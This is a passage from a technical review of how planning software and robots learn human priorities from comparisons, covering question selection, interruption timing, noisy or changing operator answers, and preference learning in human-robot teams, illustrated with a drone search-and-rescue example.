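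Some participants in a related experiment disliked waiting about 45 seconds for the software to produce each question. One said it was tricky to work out the purpose of the questions. Software could display the purpose of each question, an idea that *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) explores with a robot that carries coffee.

### Inventing situations to ask about

A good measure can't help if none of the available pairs is informative, for example because the quickest route always uses the least battery too. In that case, the software could present a hypothetical headwind that makes the quickest route use more battery than a slower one, and ask which route the coordinator would choose.

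*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates this idea. It draws many sets of weights from its current beliefs, keeps a few that differ strongly, and plans the best behaviour for each. It then calculates the expected information from every pair of behaviours and selects the pair with the most. The two alternatives are counterfactual because each shows what the robot would do if the person had a particular set of priorities.

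An outer search varies the situation, such as the wind, the objects on a table or the surface of a street. It repeats the whole calculation for each situation it tries and uses the results to choose the next one. The person then sees the most informative pair from the most informative situation.

In simulation, CRED learned to land a spacecraft, carry coffee across a cluttered table and deliver food through a street network. Tung and colleagues measured the correlation between the true scores of many possible behaviours and the scores CRED learned, where 1 is a perfect match. CRED reached 0.998 for landing, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for deliveries. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions for landing and within 10 for the table. Removing either the counterfactual alternatives or the invented situations made learning slower or less accurate.

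Twenty-five people then tried CRED and two other methods on the table and delivery tasks, answering six questions per task with each. One alternative generated random movements in random situations. The other started from the best behaviour according to its current average beliefs and added random variation. The table gives the medians:

| Median result | CRED | Random movements and situations | Variations on the current best guess |
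|---|---|---|---|
| Match with true scores, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Match with true scores, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Rated workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantages were all statistically significant except its lead in accuracy over random movements on the table task, even though the gap between the medians there was large. Both methods had a few very poor results on that task, perhaps because some participants did not follow the instructions.

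The delivery task also shows why tests with simulated users are not enough. In simulation, random movements in random situations were competitive with CRED on this task. The random routes varied more because they did not have to reach the customer, and a simulated user could compare them easily, but people found them harder to interpret.

Tung and colleagues told participants which preferences to teach the robots, instead of having them teach their own. Participants were to avoid moving the coffee over electronics and to keep the delivery robot off asphalt. The researchers then compared the results with weights they had set themselves. This let them measure accuracy, but someone with a real stake in the task might answer less consistently. People may also choose differently in an imagined headwind than in a real one. Searching through situations also takes a lot of computing, so the method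 is better suited to teaching between searches than to asking questions during one.

### Asking in batches

Preparing several questions at once can cut the waiting time, but the software then has to choose them all before it receives any answers. If it took the ten highest-scoring pairs, many would be nearly identical, and the later answers would add little. The questions in a good batch therefore need to be different from each other as well as informative.

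Bıyık tested several ways of doing this. In a simple one, called successive elimination, the software starts with the 200 most promising pairs, then repeatedly finds the two most similar and discards the less promising of them until ten remain. A more elaborate method, which weighs variety against informativeness mathematically, learned better on most tasks but needed more tuning.

Designing questions in batches of ten took about 4 to 11 seconds of computing per question, compared with 79 to 189 seconds when each question was designed separately. Part of that saving came from choosing among ready-made pairs, which software can also do for single questions. In a simple simulated test, the software learned more per answer from questions designed one at a time than from batches, and more from either than from random questions.

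Ten people answered 150 batched questions on each of two tasks. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing objects into baskets. A coordinator could not answer that many questions during a search, but might finish a batch in a quiet hour at base. Several coordinators could also share a batch if the software is meant to learn the team's priorities rather than one person's.

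### Knowing when to stop

Questions tend to become less useful as the software learns. Bıyık and colleagues propose giving each one a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and subtracting that from its value:

net value = expected information − cost of asking

The software asks the question with the highest net value and stops when that value is negative. Suppose the burden of each question on the coordinator is equivalent to 0.1 bits. Comparing A and B is worth 0.18 bits, so the software asks for that comparison. After the coordinator picks B, comparing plans C and D is worth only about 0.07 bits. If no better pair is available, the software should stop.

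Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal, but their proof compares stopping only with asking a fixed list of further questions. Software that uses each answer to choose the next question can sometimes do better by asking a question with a slightly negative net value, because the answer may make the next question more valuable.

A harder problem is deciding how much information, in bits, a question must offer to be worth asking. In the simulations, this threshold was lower for pairs that differed mainly in one feature, since these may be easier to interpret. The researchers adjusted the overall threshold using 100 simulated users, so that the software would stop asking roughly when learning levelled off. With 100 new simulated users, it stopped close to the best moment. The rule therefore works once someone has set a suitable threshold, but the simulations did not measure how much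 thirty seconds of a busy coordinator's attention is worth.

Expected information also counts what the software might learn about the weights without changing tonight's plan, which is no reason to interrupt a search.

### When to interrupt

A question meant to teach the system a lasting preference can usually wait until the coordinator is off the phone, but a new search plan often can't wait because it may be out of date in ten minutes. Interruption experiments using OPS-USERS, the simulation in which one operator supervises several unmanned vehicles, concern this more urgent case.

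In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues prompted operators to review new schedules every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The planner could produce a better schedule about every ten seconds, but the experimenters held new ones back until the next prompt. Each of the 31 participants completed three ten-minute missions, one at each interval.

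Only nine of the 31 participants consistently reviewed the schedules when prompted. The others ignored some or all of the prompts. Cummings and colleagues analysed only the nine, who had performed significantly better than the rest. The nine changed about 30 per cent of the planner's schedules and found up to 50 per cent more targets than an operator instructed to accept every schedule.

The interval between prompts had no significant overall effect on the nine operators' results. In direct comparisons, however, they searched less ground and found fewer targets with prompts every 30 seconds than with prompts every 120 seconds. Results at 45 and 120 seconds did not differ significantly. The operators were busy about 44 per cent of the time on average, and this did not vary significantly with the interval.

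Interruption may not be the only reason for the poorer results at 30 seconds. The vehicles searched whenever they had time to spare, and longer gaps between schedules gave them more of it. Even the operator who accepted everything, and so had no decisions for the prompts to disrupt, covered more ground with longer intervals. The nine participants had more video-game experience than average and no military experience, so a professional crew might respond differently.

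The more important result for a designer may be that 22 participants did not keep up with the prompts. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) responded by adding a dial that let operators set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds. Operators could also switch the prompts off. Twenty-nine people each completed three 15-minute missions, with the dial initially at 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

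Operators used the dial in 62 per cent of the missions, but the starting value still influenced them:

| Starting interval | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never changed it, out of 29 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Median of operators' average interval, in seconds | 30 | 45 | 93 |
| Median interval at the end, in seconds | 30 | 45 | 69 |

The medians leave out missions in which operators switched the prompts off. Operators who changed the setting tended to lengthen the short intervals and shorten the long one. Clare and colleagues suggest that boredom may explain why many would not wait two minutes.

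Operators again performed worse when they started at 30 seconds. They found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time, although the area they searched did not differ significantly. They destroyed more hostile targets when they started at 45 seconds than at any other starting interval. The starting interval did not significantly affect how often operators opened the schedule comparison tool. The frequent alerts may therefore have distracted them even when they did not respond, but the experiment did not test this directly. The average interval each operator chose did not correlate with any measure of performance.

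The dial's clearest benefit was a more even workload. Shorter intervals had made operators busier when prompts were fixed, according to Clare and colleagues, but with the dial, the three starting intervals led to no significant difference in busy time or self-rated workload. This comparison is between two experiments, though, and more than half of the 29 operators had used the simulation in an earlier experiment. The dial did not improve performance overall.

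Designers therefore still need to choose a good default interval, even when operators can change it. Many operators will keep the default, and a coordinator in the middle of a search has little time to try other settings.

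## Handling mistaken, inconsistent and changing answers

Suppose a dozen earlier choices suggest the coordinator cares mostly about coverage, but the coordinator then picks plan B, which searches only half the ground and saves the battery. The planning software will lower its estimate of the weight on coverage, whatever the reason for the choice. But the coordinator may have pressed the wrong button, or the two plans may have seemed so close that the choice was almost a guess. Plan B may have passed over the hut, which the designers left out of the objective. Or a storm warning may have changed the coordinator's priorities since the last question.

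Each of these causes calls for a different response. One answer can't show which of them is at work, but a record of many answers often can:

| Cause | If the same pair comes up again | Where the surprising answers occur | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | The operator usually gives the other answer | Anywhere, even where one plan is plainly better | Allow for a small share of random answers, and add an "undo" button |
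| A hard choice | The answer may go either way | On pairs with nearly equal scores | Offer "about equal", or ask about a clearer pair |
| A preference the designers left out | The operator gives the same answer | On pairs that differ in something the software doesn't measure | Ask for the reason and add the feature |
| A preference that has changed | The operator stands by the new answer | After a particular time or event | Rely more on recent answers, or model the change |

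If the software treats a left-out or changed preference as random error, it discards what the coordinator was trying to tell it.

### What a wrong β does

The consistency parameter β determines how much the software learns from each answer. With β at 5, one choice of plan B raised the belief in weights of 0.2 on coverage and 0.8 on reserve from 0.33 to 0.51. With β at 1, which models a coordinator who makes more errors, the same answer raises this belief only to 0.38. If the coordinator is careful, the software needs more answers than it should with β at 1, but its beliefs still move in the right direction.

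A β that is too high can push them in the wrong direction. Suppose the coordinator's true weights are 0.8 on coverage and 0.2 on reserve, and the software asks about plans A and B four times in one day. The coordinator picks A three times and B once, which is the average result for someone with these weights and a β of 5. The table shows what the software would conclude under different assumptions:

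| Assumed β | Belief in 0.2, 0.8 after a single "B" | Belief in the true weights after three "A"s and one "B" | Belief in 0.5, 0.5 after the same four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 20, with one answer in ten random | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

With β at 20, someone with the true weights would pick B only about 1 per cent of the time. Balanced weights would make both answers fairly likely, so the software rates them as more probable for this coordinator, despite three correct answers and only one mistake.

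*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) presents theoretical and experimental evidence that overestimating β is particularly harmful and that learning β from data helps avoid the harm. A designer who has to guess β should therefore err on the low side.

The last row of the table uses a different remedy, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces to Christiano and colleagues. It gives every answer the same chance of being an error, however easy the question:

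probability of an answer = (1 − slip rate) × (probability from the choice model) + slip rate / 2

This suits slips, since an operator can press the wrong button on any question. β suits hard choices better, because it makes errors more likely when the scores are close. Software can use both.

### Estimating β

An operator's choices alone can't reveal β if the scale of the scores is also unknown. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimating it takes a calibration objective, meaning a set of choices for which the researchers already know the scores. In the rescue example, a trainer could ask the coordinator to answer some practice questions as if coverage counted four times as much as battery reserve. For pairs with the same known gap in score, the choice model then gives:

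β = log(times the operator picked the better plan / times the operator picked the worse plan) / gap in score

Under those weights, plan A scores 0.22 higher than plan B. A coordinator who picked the better plan in 15 of 20 questions with that gap would have a β of about 5, and one who picked it in 18 of 20 would have a β of about 10. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate, since 15 out of 20 is compatible with any β from about 0.6 to 9. The coordinator will probably also answer more carefully in a quiet training room than at two in the morning with a family waiting for news. A β measured in training is therefore likely to be too high for a real search, and overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

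Software that requires the weights to add up to 1 has already fixed the scale, so it can treat β as one more unknown and update its estimates of β and the weights together. However, it may mistake a missing feature for carelessness. If the coordinator keeps choosing plans that pass over the hut, and no feature records this, the software may find no weights that explain the choices and estimate a low β instead.

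A single value of β may not suit every query or person. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites work by Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) in which β depends on the query and can differ between people. The value can also depend on the form of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* gives the example of a robot that wrongly assumes a person demonstrates well and so learns the wrong objective. A robot that has learned how unreliable the demonstrations are can ask for comparisons instead.

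### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

Researchers often can't tell what a real person's answer should have been, so many test their methods on scripted teachers. These are programs that answer according to a known objective, with errors added deliberately. The kind of error strongly affects the results.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, compared two kinds of scripted teacher. A "stochastic" teacher errs mostly on close pairs, as the choice model expects. A "mistaken" teacher gives the wrong answer on a fixed share of pairs, easy and hard alike. A standard method of learning from comparisons trained a simulated robot arm with each:

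| Teacher | Robot's success rate |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | 71.8% |
| Mistaken on 10% of pairs | 16.0% |
| Mistaken on 15% of pairs | 2.3% |

An operator who mistakenly picks the slightly worse of two similar movements misleads the robot only a little, but one who prefers a failure to a success teaches it that failing is good. Neural networks are especially vulnerable to this second kind of mistake because training adjusts them most strongly when they had given the operator's answer a low probability.

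An error rate of 10 per cent is realistic. In the groupwise-comparison experiment by Kompatscher and colleagues, 10.8 to 12.8 per cent of people's preferences were wrong. People probably make a larger share of their errors on close pairs than the scripted mistaken teacher does, so the drop to 16 per cent may overstate the harm from human errors. But the scripted errors are random, while a person who misunderstands the task will make the same error repeatedly.

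Cao and colleagues propose starting the robot with a rough objective, such as moving the hand towards the object, written by an engineer or a language model. The software then learns a correction to this objective from the comparisons. They report that this makes learning more robust to noisy answers, although in an earlier version of the paper the improvement was only slight when the teacher made mistakes. The method worked better when the starting objective was bad. When they reversed the objective, so that it rewarded the robot for moving away from the goal, the robot still learned the task from correct comparisons, though in one test it learned more slowly than with no starting objective.

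For the rescue team, this suggests that the quality of the coordinator's answers matters more than the quality of the designers' first guess at the weights.

### People who disagree with the official score

A scripted teacher departs from the official score only by mistake. People sometimes do so because they care about something else.

In the mission-planning study by Forest and colleagues, operators set their own tolerance for risk, and the plans that scored best on target value and time came from an interface that gave them no control over the weights. Clare and colleagues add that the operators found it intuitive to adjust the weights and trusted the planner's solutions more when they could.

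Haste is unlikely to explain the lower scores, because the operators were planning in advance and had up to 15 minutes. Software trying to learn their priorities from target value and time alone would have recorded each cautious choice as an error. This would have been easy to fix, since the planner already measured risk.

Cao and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they asked five volunteers to compare movements of a simulated robot arm that was learning to open a window. For some pairs, most volunteers preferred the movement with the lower official score. Cao and colleagues explain that a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. The score depended only on how close the robot's hand was to the window handle and how close the handle was to its open position, so it did not account for smoothness.

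An earlier version of the study's interface displayed each movement's total score above the animation to help people who couldn't decide. People still often preferred the lower-scoring movement, so not knowing the scores can't explain their choices. The study had five volunteers and a few example pairs, which is too few to tell how common such disagreements are, but the results show that an experiment can overstate how often people make mistakes if it counts every disagreement with the official score as one.

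When an operator repeatedly makes the same surprising choice, designers should check whether the chosen plans share a feature before lowering β. If they do, designers also have to decide whether a preference for that feature belongs in the objective, since operators can be wrong about what matters.

### Turning drifting ratings into comparisons

Live ratings are another source of inconsistency, because people's standards can change as they watch. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined recordings of 50 people who had rated a program while it learned three games: bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Each person watched each game for 5 or 10 minutes and continuously rated the program's behaviour from −1 to 1.

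Ji and Chen suspected that people reward a beginner for exploring but later expect it to head for the goal. They compared nearly identical moments at least 100 steps apart and found that the ratings often differed widely. The pattern was less clear in bowling, where the scene changes little. The comparison relied on visual inspection and can't distinguish a changed standard from a lapse in attention. Either way, it will be hard to train a model to predict the ratings.

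Suppose the coordinator rates a wide sweep by the drones 0.6 at noon, then rates the same sweep 0.1 at four, when fog is closing in on the hut. A model trained on both ratings will predict about 0.35, which is wrong for both times.

Pref-GUIDE avoids the problem of people's rating standards changing over time by comparing only ratings given close together. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and turns them into 45 pairs. In each pair, the moment with the higher rating counts as preferred, but if the two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. It then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a model of that person's preferences on the pairs. The autonomous system keeps learning from this model after the person has left.

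A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines the models of all 50 people. Every model votes on each pair, and the average vote becomes the label. If 40 models vote for one moment and 10 for the other, the label records a clear but not unanimous preference.

Ji and Chen compared both versions with GUIDE, an earlier method that predicts the ratings directly. They used the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests, who had tended to give better guidance, and then all 50:

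| | Top 15 people | All 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from each person alone | Better than GUIDE in all three games | Slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt |
| Comparisons with voting | Best overall | Best overall |

In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, voting even led to better play than a detailed scoring rule written by experts. Performance fell when Ji and Chen removed either the five-second window or the allowance for ties. In the two harder games, pooling everyone's data to train a single model worked less well than voting.

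The poor result in the treasure hunt shows that comparing neighbouring ratings can't make up for feedback from someone who isn't paying attention. Voting can, but it needs many people who want the same thing, and all 50 people in the treasure hunt wanted the program to find the treasure. If half of a rescue service's coordinators wanted to save battery and the other half wanted to cover more ground, a vote would produce a compromise that might suit neither group. A rescue also has only one coordinator at a time, so the software may have no one else's feedback to combine.

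Five-second windows also limit what the software can learn. It can detect that the drones flew better at one moment than a few seconds earlier, but it never directly compares a good hour with a bad one. Ji and Chen used the same window and margin for everyone, although they suggest that a short warm-up could help fit these settings to each person.

### Priorities that change during a task

Comparing only recent answers keeps old standards from distorting the data, but it doesn't help the software predict the next change. Bıyık models changing preferences as a set of modes, each with its own weights. For example, a usually patient driver may get stuck behind a slow car and start caring more about speed than about keeping their distance. Software that assumes one fixed set of weights would treat the impatient choices as noise.

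In Bıyık's model, the chance of moving to a new mode depends on how natural the switch is and on what the person has just experienced:

chance of switching to a mode ∝ (usual chance of that switch) × (how well the mode suits what just happened)

The symbol ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the coordinator has a "cover ground" mode and a "save battery" mode, and normally has a 10 per cent chance of switching from "cover ground" to "save battery" between questions. Then a storm warning arrives, which fits "save battery" four times as well as "cover ground" (0.8 against 0.2). The products are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for switching and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for staying, so the chance of switching rises to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31 per cent.

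To learn how people switch between preferences, Bıyık proposes a linked series of questions. The person first watches a short scene, such as another car cutting in, which sets the mood. They then choose between two ways the scene could continue, and then between two continuations of the one they chose. The linked answers can reveal what makes the person switch between preferring caution and preferring speed, while answers to separate questions would show only that the person sometimes prefers each.

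The model needs more answers than one with a fixed set of weights, because the software has to learn the weights for every mode and the rules for switching. Designers also have to choose the number of modes and supply the usual chances of switching. A simpler option is to make old answers count for less. This works for gradual changes, but after a storm passes the software would have to relearn the coordinator's ordinary priorities.

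Some operators seem to change their minds when in fact someone else has taken over. If one coordinator hands over to another at midnight, the software may treat both people's answers as coming from one inconsistent person. Bıyık describes a method for learning several people's weights from a mixed set of rankings, along with the share of the answers that each person's weights explain. A rescue team can usually solve the problem more simply by having coordinators log in.

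### Asking for a reason

Some errors come from carelessness, and asking people to explain their choices may reduce them. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,749 comparisons from online workers, who watched pairs of videos of simulated robots attempting the same task. The workers didn't know which software controlled which robot. They described what each robot had done before choosing the better one or declaring a tie.

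Jangir and colleagues report that requiring a written justification made the answers more accurate, but they give no figures for the size of the effect. They added the requirement mainly to keep people engaged, and it is plausible that someone who has to describe both videos will actually watch them.

The workers also had to get at least eight answers right on a quiz of ten pairs, each with an obvious winner. Someone picking robots at random would pass about 5 per cent of the time. A quiz like this can screen out people who aren't paying attention or don't understand the task, but it can also exclude people whose priorities differ from the designers'. If an experienced coordinator failed a quiz on search plans, the designers should check their answer key before excluding that person.

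A coordinator's reason can also help to separate the four causes of a surprising answer. "I meant A" points to a slip, "there's nothing in it" to a hard choice, "B goes past the hut" to a missing feature and "the storm's coming early" to a change. Writing a reason for every choice would take too long during a search, so the software could ask for one only when it had given the coordinator's answer a low probability, and a spoken sentence would be enough.

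### Checks an operating team can run

A team can test how consistent an operator is by repeating some questions. The software should wait before it repeats a pair and swap the plans' positions on the screen, so that the operator is less likely to answer from memory. Some disagreement between answers is normal even when priorities are completely stable. For plans A and B, a coordinator with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a β of 5 would give the same answer twice only about 63 per cent of the time. For plans whose scores differ by 0.5, the figure is 86 per cent. Frequent reversals on such easy pairs suggest slips or a change in priorities.

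The team can also hold back some answers, perhaps one in five, test whether the software predicts them, and compare its accuracy with the coordinator's consistency on repeated questions. If a coordinator gives the same answer to nine repeated questions out of ten, without relying on memory, a good model should predict at least 90 per cent of the answers to similar questions. If the software predicts only 60 per cent, the coordinator's carelessness is not the main problem. A drop in accuracy after a certain date points to changed priorities, while errors that cluster around certain places or kinds of plan point to a missing feature. Because a single search yields few answers, the team may have to combine answers from several searches to get reliable percentages.

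Finally, the software can ask for confirmation before a learned priority takes effect. If the coordinator repeatedly chose to save battery during a stormy night, the software could offer to use this priority for that night only, keep it for future searches or discard it. It should also show the plans it would propose for an ordinary calm day under the old and new weights, so the coordinator could see that the new weights would leave half the ground unsearched.

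Operators who accept recommended plans without checking them may also confirm a new priority without checking it. The debrief after the search is therefore a better time to ask them to confirm it, and a second coordinator could review any change that would affect everyone's searches.

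## Giving feedback while sharing the work

When an operator does part of the search, the value of the drone's behaviour depends on what the operator is about to do, whereas a coordinator at base can judge two drone plans on their own.

### North or south

Suppose the operator is now a searcher on foot, working with one drone in a valley that runs north and south from the trailhead. Each of them has time to search one end before dark. The team scores 100 if they split up and 60 if they both search the same end:

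| | Searcher goes north | Searcher goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Drone goes north | 60 | 100 |
| Drone goes south | 100 | 60 |

After each search, the searcher sees two possible drone flights, one north and one south, and picks the one that would have been better. The display shows only the drone, but the better flight is the one in the opposite direction from where the searcher went that day. When the searcher goes each way equally often, the answers cancel out, and the Bradley–Terry model gives both flights the same score. Every answer is correct, but together they look like random choices. A drone trained on them doesn't learn to favor either end, so it averages 80.

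To avoid this, the software should ask about joint behaviour, meaning what the drone and the searcher do together. If it shows "drone north, searcher south" next to "both north", a careful searcher will give the same answer every day. The objective also needs a feature that describes the team, such as the share of the valley that at least one of them searches. A weighted sum of "the drone goes north" and "the searcher goes north" can't represent a preference for splitting up, because any weight on the drone going north applies wherever the searcher goes.

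Even a drone with the right objective still averages 80 if it can't tell where the searcher is going. A drone that knows the searcher's plan goes to the other end, and the team scores 100. If it predicts the plan correctly with probability p, then:

average score = 60 + 40 × p

If the drone predicts the searcher's direction correctly nine times out of ten, the average score is 96. Knowing the searcher's habits also helps. If the searcher goes north on 70 per cent of days, a drone that always flies south averages 88. The drone could also wait at the trailhead to see which way the searcher turns, which is better than guessing at random if the delay lowers the score by less than 20 points.

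The searcher could instead adapt to the drone. If the searcher knows that the drone always flies north, the searcher can go south and the team scores 100. But the searcher may have a reason to go north, such as a bad knee and a steep path at the southern end.

### A game with one shared score

*Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) models this problem as a formal game. It builds on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 formulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a person and a robot share one score but only the person knows how to calculate it. In the new version, the robot learns the score by asking the person to compare examples of joint behaviour.

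The person first works out which pairs of strategies, one for themselves and one for the robot, would do the job acceptably. A strategy, or policy, is a rule for what to do in each situation. The person then follows their half of one such pair, while the robot starts by acting at random. The robot records what they both do, picks two of the records and asks the person which is better. The person chooses the one that better fits the strategies they had in mind for both of them. The robot trains a neural network on the answers and practises behaving in ways that the network scores highly.

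Bhambri and colleagues add two quantities that don't arise when the person only watches. Human flexibility describes the set of strategies that the person is willing to follow. (The paper numbers its levels inconsistently, so it is simplest to count the strategies.) Access to the human's policy is the share of training in which the robot can find out what the person would really do:

access = training episodes with the person's real actions / all training episodes

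With an access of 0.5, the robot has to simulate the person's actions for half of its training. Full access demands a lot of the person, who would have to keep acting throughout training that can take millions of steps.

Bhambri and colleagues use the term Specified Orchestration for the case with one human strategy and full access. In the valley, this would mean that the searcher always goes north and the drone knows it. The searcher's behaviour is then as fixed as the terrain, so the drone's task becomes an ordinary single-robot learning problem. Bhambri and colleagues treat the results in this case as a loose upper limit on how well a robot can learn from comparisons in a team. The team could still do better with a more flexible person, such as a searcher who can switch to the south if fog closes the northern end.

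### Cooking with a helper

Bhambri and colleagues studied how people cope with adapting by asking 20 people to cook and deliver onion soup with a helper agent in a simple video game. In the adaptive case, participants could choose any action and had to respond to what the helper did. In the rigid case, which represented Specified Orchestration, they received a plan and the interface highlighted each next action in red.

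Everyone completed the task in the rigid case. In the adaptive case, six people adapted to the helper by taking a bowl from the station where it passed items, and only two of them finished. Ten people ignored the helper's strategy and took a bowl from their own dispenser, and all ten finished.

These groups add up to 16, and the main text doesn't account for the other four people. So between 12 and 16 of the 20 people, or 60 to 80 per cent, could have finished in the adaptive case. The paper's introduction gives 50 per cent, which counts only the ten who finished without adapting.

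According to the main text, people took 93 seconds on average in the adaptive case and 46 seconds in the rigid one. The appendix also reports the length of the whole session, but its text gives 121 seconds for the adaptive case and 76 for the rigid one, while its table gives 112 and 81. The rigid case was faster in all three sets of figures, and the difference in session time was statistically significant.

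Participants also compared the workload of the two cases on a scale from 1 (most in the adaptive case) to 7 (most in the rigid case), where 4 meant no difference:

| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Mental demand of the whole task | 3.1 |
| Mental demand of choosing actions | 3.05 |
| Mental demand of predicting the helper | 3.3 |
| Time pressure | 3.25 |
| Frustration or stress | 3.35 |

All five averages are on the side of the scale that indicates a higher load in the adaptive case, less than one point from the middle. On a separate five-point scale, frustration with deciding what to do next averaged 2.75 in the adaptive case and 2.2 in the rigid one.

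The design makes it hard to attribute these differences to flexibility alone. In the rigid case, people had a plan and a highlight that showed them what to do next, which would probably speed up anyone. The paper doesn't report varying the order of the two cases, so practice may also have contributed to the differences. The study does show that an instruction to adapt can fail when people can't easily work out what their teammate is doing. It provides no evidence on comparative feedback, because the participants didn't compare anything and the helper didn't learn.

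### Scripted partners

Bhambri and colleagues tested the learning itself in simulation, with three existing algorithms that learn from comparisons. PEBBLE tries varied behaviour before collecting any comparisons, and rescores its old experience whenever its learned objective changes. RUNE explores more where the learned objective is uncertain, and SURF adds training data from behaviour that nobody has compared.

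In three driving tasks, the robot's car had to overtake the human's car on the side the human preferred and merge into its lane. In five walking and swimming tasks, the human and the robot controlled different joints of one body. For example, the human moved the right leg of a two-legged walker and the robot moved the left.

No people took part in these tests. Scripted partners supplied the human's actions, and a scripted teacher that never made mistakes supplied the feedback. The teacher could answer up to 800 questions in the driving tasks and 1,400 in the others, far more than a searcher could manage in the field.

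All three algorithms did best under Specified Orchestration, and RUNE generally outperformed the other two. Performance fell when the scripted partner switched between three strategies, especially in a task where one member controlled the front of a running body and the other controlled the back. Without access to the partner's actions, all three algorithms did significantly worse in the driving tasks and the running task. With partial access, performance dropped sharply as soon as the access ended.

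The drop probably overstates the harm from limited access, because the robot treated its partner's actions as random once it could no longer see them. A drone that has watched a searcher for half a season could predict that searcher's actions much better, but Bhambri and colleagues leave such predictions to future work.

The test of flexibility has a similar problem. The scripted partner picked one of its three strategies at random at the start of each episode, whatever the robot was doing. A flexible searcher would see the drone heading north and go south. The simulations therefore show that an unpredictable partner is harder to learn with, but they don't test whether a person who is willing to adapt makes the team worse.

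### Choosing which joint behaviours to compare

Software can learn surprisingly little from a record of successful teamwork. If every stored search shows the drone in the north and the searcher in the south, the software has no evidence that having both search the same end would have lost the team 40 points.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this point in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no member can do better by changing alone. Both ways of splitting up in the valley are equilibria. Comparisons of records are enough to learn an equilibrium if the records cover it and every case in which one member departs from it, but not if they cover only the equilibrium. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) relies on the same condition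 for a method that tolerates some corrupted data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on teams made up entirely of software, with simulated preferences. In a cooking game for two, they kept the number of records the same and changed the mix:

| Records used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Expert teams only | 3 |
| Three quarters expert teams, one quarter teams acting at random | 35 |
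| Half expert teams, one quarter teams with one weaker member, one quarter random | 222 |
| Equal shares of expert teams, teams with one weaker member, weaker teams and random | 239 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing some of the expert records with ones in which a single team member played less well. But the mix of records hardly mattered in the simplest game, and in a chase that required precise movement, a high share of expert records mattered more than variety.

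For the drone, this suggests asking the searcher to compare two searches in which only one team member behaves differently. If both change their behavior, a single answer can't show whose change mattered. A simulator can produce such a pair, and nobody should send a drone to the wrong end of the valley during a real rescue to collect one.

Later work has applied joint comparisons to language models. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) compares whole histories of what a team of models observed and did, pairing the current team's attempts with those of an earlier version or another model. As in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, no person does any of the task.

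### Comparing teammates after working with them

People can compare joint behaviour right after taking part in it. In McDonald and Gonzalez's *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 59 people played a cooking game with two AI partners, 45 seconds with each, and then said which one they preferred. Each person made ten comparisons. One partner had trained only with copies of itself, while the other had trained with a wide range of priorities and behaviours. Most people preferred the second partner in four of the five kitchens, the same four where teams scored significantly higher with it.

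McDonald and Gonzalez used the answers to evaluate the partners, but software could also learn from them. It would have to account for how well the person played, since someone who played badly in the first round may prefer the second partner for that reason alone. The method is also slow, because each comparison takes about 90 seconds of play.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, studied 241 people playing the cooperative card game Hanabi with AI agents. The final score was a worse predictor of people's preferences among the agents than other measures, including how varied an agent's actions were and how well it worked with other AI agents. A searcher who prefers one drone's behaviour may therefore be responding to something other than how well the search went.

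One possible factor is control over the partner's priorities. In a second experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez, 116 people played with three partners: one whose priorities they could set before each round, one whose fixed priorities they could see, and one whose priorities were hidden. With the first, they could encourage or discourage two actions, delivering dishes and putting onions in the pot. Allowing for differences in score, people rated the partner they could control as more effective and enjoyable than the other two.

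In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people wanted a partner they could predict. A searcher might likewise prefer a drone that always covers the north, because it is easier to plan around.

### Predicting what the operator will do

Prediction is harder in a real search than in the valley example, where the drone has only two possibilities to consider. A real searcher may disappear under trees for twenty minutes. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, built an agent for partners who move in and out of view. It estimates where the partner could have gone since it last saw them, what they will probably do next and what they tend to do over longer periods. During training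 it can check these estimates against the partner's recorded position and actions, but afterwards it has only its own observations.

Yang and colleagues tested the agent with 12 simulated partners it had not encountered before, and it had the highest average score in all four layouts. It scored 249 in the most open layout, against 166 for the next best method, but led by only 25 to 24 in another.

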